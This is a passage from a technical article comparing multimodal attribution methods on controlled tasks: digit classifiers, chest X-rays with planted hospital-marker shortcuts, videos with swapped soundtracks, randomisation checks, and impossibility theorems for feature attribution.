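| Input × gradient | 83.9 : 16.1 | 94.3% | 77.3 : 22.7 | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1 : 36.9 | 99.7% | 51.6 : 48.4 | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0 : 55.0 | 28.0% | 35.4 : 64.6 | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9 : 44.1 | 67.7% | 30.7 : 69.3 | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7 : 48.3 | 57.3% | 26.5 : 73.5 | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2 : 1.8 | 100% | 2.0 : 91.9 | 100% |
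| CMA | 87.7 : 4.9 | 100% | 4.8 : 88.5 | 100% |
| SHAPE | 10.0 : 2.2 | – | 4.2 : 91.6 | – |

The last three methods assign the rest to an interaction. SHAPE scores whole datasets, so it has no hit rate.

Input × gradient picked the image as the deciding modality for most inputs, whichever modality actually decided, so a test on the first classifier alone would make it look very accurate. It averages 53% over the two classifiers, and always picking the image would average 50%. MM-SHAP averages 63%, KernelSHAP 70%, MultiViz 79% and EAGLE 81%.

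When the text determined the prediction, input × gradient was wrong for 88% of the inputs and KernelSHAP for 60%. Both methods must therefore have attributed the prediction to the image for at least 48% of the inputs. On those inputs, a researcher who used one method to confirm the other would have been confident of the wrong answer.

KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP both estimate Shapley values for parts of the input, yet on average they assign the larger share to different modalities for the image-dependent classifier. MM-SHAP's image share is higher when the prediction depends on the image, but only by 10 percentage points, compared with 89 for InterSHAP and 83 for CMA. Estimation errors, which add up when a method takes absolute values, may explain part of this.

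SHAPE assigns 87.8% to the interaction for a classifier that needs only the image. This could happen if replacing the text with zeros stopped the classifier from working. The image would then seem useless without the text, even though the number in the text is irrelevant.

### What the perfect scores show

CMA is Hasić and colleagues' own method, and they also decided how to run the other seven methods. For methods that score only individual parts of the input, they had to choose how to add up the scores, and that choice can change which modality comes out as dominant. A comparison by researchers with no method of their own in the test would be more convincing.

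InterSHAP and CMA, the two methods that were always right, resemble the way Hasić and colleagues defined the correct answers. Both methods replace a whole modality and measure how the output changes, and the researchers checked each classifier's reliance by altering one modality at a time. This similarity gave the two methods an advantage, but the other methods were still wrong, because a classifier that reads only the number doesn't depend mainly on the image in any ordinary sense.

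The test shows only which modality dominates. The irrelevant modality may still shift the log-odds slightly without changing the predicted class, so the dominant modality's true share may be less than 100%. We therefore can't tell whether InterSHAP's 91.2% or CMA's 87.7% is closer to the true share.

Testing on a model that uses only the image also can't help us choose a rule for sharing credit. If the image raises the log-odds by 5 and the text adds nothing, with or without the image, then removal, addition and Shapley values all give the image 5 and the text 0.

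### Planted shortcuts

Hasić and colleagues also trained classifiers on data with shortcuts. In the digit data, a three-by-three-pixel mark in a corner indicated "0" in 2% of inputs, and a line of text beginning "Site:" revealed the label in 2%. In the chest X-rays, the shortcut was the hospital marker described earlier.

To make sure that a shortcut determined the prediction, they kept only inputs where the classifier followed it over conflicting evidence. The classifier did this for 83% of inputs with the corner mark, 77% with the "Site:" line and 97% with the hospital marker. In the digit data, CMA's average image share rose from 40% without a shortcut to 75% with the corner mark, and the text share rose from 41% to 73% with the "Site:" line.

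They then tested whether inputs with a shortcut stand out. For each method, they measured how far an input's scores were from those of a reference group of mostly ordinary inputs. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random input with a shortcut looks more unusual than a random input without one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 |
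| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |

EAGLE was almost perfect on the X-rays, although it often identified the wrong modality for the image-dependent digit classifier. A method that is always biased towards text can still detect a change, because the bias also affects the reference group. With MM-SHAP, inputs with shortcuts tended to look more typical than those without.

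At a review threshold of 10%, CMA flagged every input with an image shortcut, 74% of those with a text shortcut and none without a shortcut. But only 15 digit inputs and 10 X-rays had no shortcut. Zero false alarms in 10 X-rays is compatible with a true rate of about 25%, which would be far too high for a busy hospital.

This kind of detection also requires the shortcut to be rare. The reference group of 100 X-rays contained four with the marker. If half of a hospital's X-rays had it, relying on the marker would look normal.

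CMA located image shortcuts more accurately than the other methods. The score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the real shortcut, divided by the total area the two cover. CMA scored 0.97 for the corner mark and 0.84 for the hospital marker, while the next best method, MultiViz, scored 0.56 and 0.15. InterSHAP doesn't give a location.

### Known formulas

Each input's contribution can also be known by generating the output from a formula. Amit and colleagues drew two independent, normally distributed inputs, X₁ and X₂. Besides the sum discussed earlier, they tested the product X₁X₂, the weighted sums X₁ + 10X₂ and X₁ + 100X₂, and X₂ alone. As they expected, their score, which is based on unique information, gave the inputs about equal credit for the product and shifted credit towards X₂ for the weighted sums.

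The sum and the product are weak tests, because a score that always returned 50% would pass both. The weighted sums are better because they can show whether a score moves in the right direction, but the correct percentage depends on how contribution is defined. For X₁ + 10X₂, X₂ accounts for 91% of the average absolute effect, 99% of the variance and 100% of the unique information.

Amit and colleagues also tested five logical rules, and their estimates of redundant, unique and synergistic information matched the theory well. But in three of the five (AND, XOR and a pair of identical inputs), neither input has any unique information under their definition. The modality share is then undefined, as it was for the sum, so these cases can't validate it.

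These tests don't use a trained network either, so they can show that an estimator works, but not whether it counts information that a network encodes but doesn't use.

### Swapped soundtracks

Cascone and colleagues swapped the soundtracks of videos, so we partly know which modality large models relied on in their tests. When a caption names an event that could only be heard, the word almost certainly comes from the sound.

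The three tracing methods usually gave audio the higher score for such words, but their scores differed in size. The table shows video's share of the combined audio and video score for these words.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MALT | 0% | 38% |
| AttnLRP | 6% | 17% |
| ALTI-Logit | 20% | 43% |

The video's share for MiniCPM-o 4.5 could be correct, since a video can make a word more likely for reasons other than showing the event. The swap shows which modality should rank first, but not what its share should be.

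The test also works only if the model mentions the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event in the audio in 28 of 50 swapped clips, but video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B did so in only 3. So there is little evidence about how well the methods work on models that rarely describe the audio.

### Random weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks in 2018 for methods that explain a model's predictions. One replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

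Liang and colleagues report that MultiViz passes both checks. But in the digit test, when the image determined the prediction, MultiViz identified the dominant modality for only 57% of the inputs. Passing these checks is a minimum requirement and is only weak evidence that the shares are right.

Failing the first check isn't conclusive for modality shares either. One of the household-robot networks described earlier had roughly balanced shares before and after training, and both measurements could be correct. Comparing the shares example by example would be a stricter test, because two unrelated networks are less likely to match on every input.

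Liang and colleagues also asked people to predict LXMERT's answers from its explanations. People who saw only the importance of each modality's parts were right 55% of the time, compared with 82% for those who saw the complete analysis. Each group had only three people, and an explanation can help people predict an answer without giving the correct modality share.

### An impossibility result

One class of methods cannot answer some questions, however well the methods perform in such tests. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether slightly whiter lungs would raise a patient's pneumonia logit. The patient's X-ray has an opacity of 0.5, and the stand-in is a black image with an opacity of 0. Three models each give a logit of 0 for the black image and 4 for the patient's X-ray.

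| How the logit changes as opacity rises | Score for the X-ray | Effect of adding 0.05 to the opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 8 per unit | 4 | +0.4 |
| Rises to 4 at an opacity of 0.4, then stays there | 4 | 0 |
| Rises to 5 at an opacity of 0.4, then falls by 10 per unit | 4 | −0.5 |

The score is 4 each time, so it can't answer the doctor's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear:

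- Complete: the scores add up to f(x) − E f(X), where f(x) is the model's output for the real input and E f(X) is its average output for the stand-ins.
- Linear: if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The proof also needs two assumptions. First, the question must concern a range of values around the real input, and some of the stand-ins must lie outside that range. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

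Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the patient's X-ray and any score, some model has both. Suppose we try to use the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Let the sensitivity and specificity be our worst-case chances of being right about models of each kind. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on several standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images. The image tests used single pixels, so they are weak evidence about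 scores for whole images.

The theorem also applies to groups of inputs, including modalities. A Shapley value for the X-ray can't by itself show whether a small change to the X-ray would alter the diagnosis. Taking absolute values or converting the scores into shares doesn't help, because the theorem covers any conclusion drawn from the scores alone. The theorem doesn't cover attention mass, which isn't complete in this sense, but that isn't evidence in favour of attention mass.

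These scores can still be meaningful despite the result. In all three models, 4 is the correct difference between the predictions for the patient's X-ray and the black image. If the question is about that difference, the range of interest includes the stand-in, and the first assumption no longer holds. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. For example, to find out whether a hospital marker matters, one can paint over it in many X-rays and compare the predictions.

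Two other impossibility results concern correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while scores for groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. For example, if an X-ray and a report contain the same information, one training run may produce a model that uses the X-ray and the next a model that uses the report, so opposite rankings can each be right for the model they describe.

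### From digits to large models

Gemma-3-4B has about four billion parameters, so the digit classifiers are simple mainly because of their task. The answer depends on one digit or one number, the two modalities never carry the same information, and the output is a single class. In a hospital, the notes often repeat what the scan shows, so a model may compensate when one of them is missing. A chatbot also writes many words, and each may depend on different evidence.

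Failure on the digit task is stronger evidence about a method's reliability than success is. If a method attributes the prediction to the image when the model relies on the text for such a simple task, there is little reason to trust it on a harder one. But a method that gives the right answer for a model that uses only one modality may still be wrong about a model that uses both.

A method that works on one large model may not work on another. MALT and AttnLRP agreed reasonably well with ablation on two models but not on MiniCPM-o 4.5. A controlled test is much more useful when it is run on the model being studied.

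Researchers who can retrain a model can plant a shortcut in it, as Hasić and colleagues did, although the retraining may also change how the model uses its other inputs. Outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial model. Hasić and colleagues used a commercial model in their dermatology test, but nobody knows how much each modality actually contributed in those cases. Outsiders can still give such a model conflicting inputs, such as a video with another clip's soundtrack, and check whether the method credits the modality that contains the evidence for each word.
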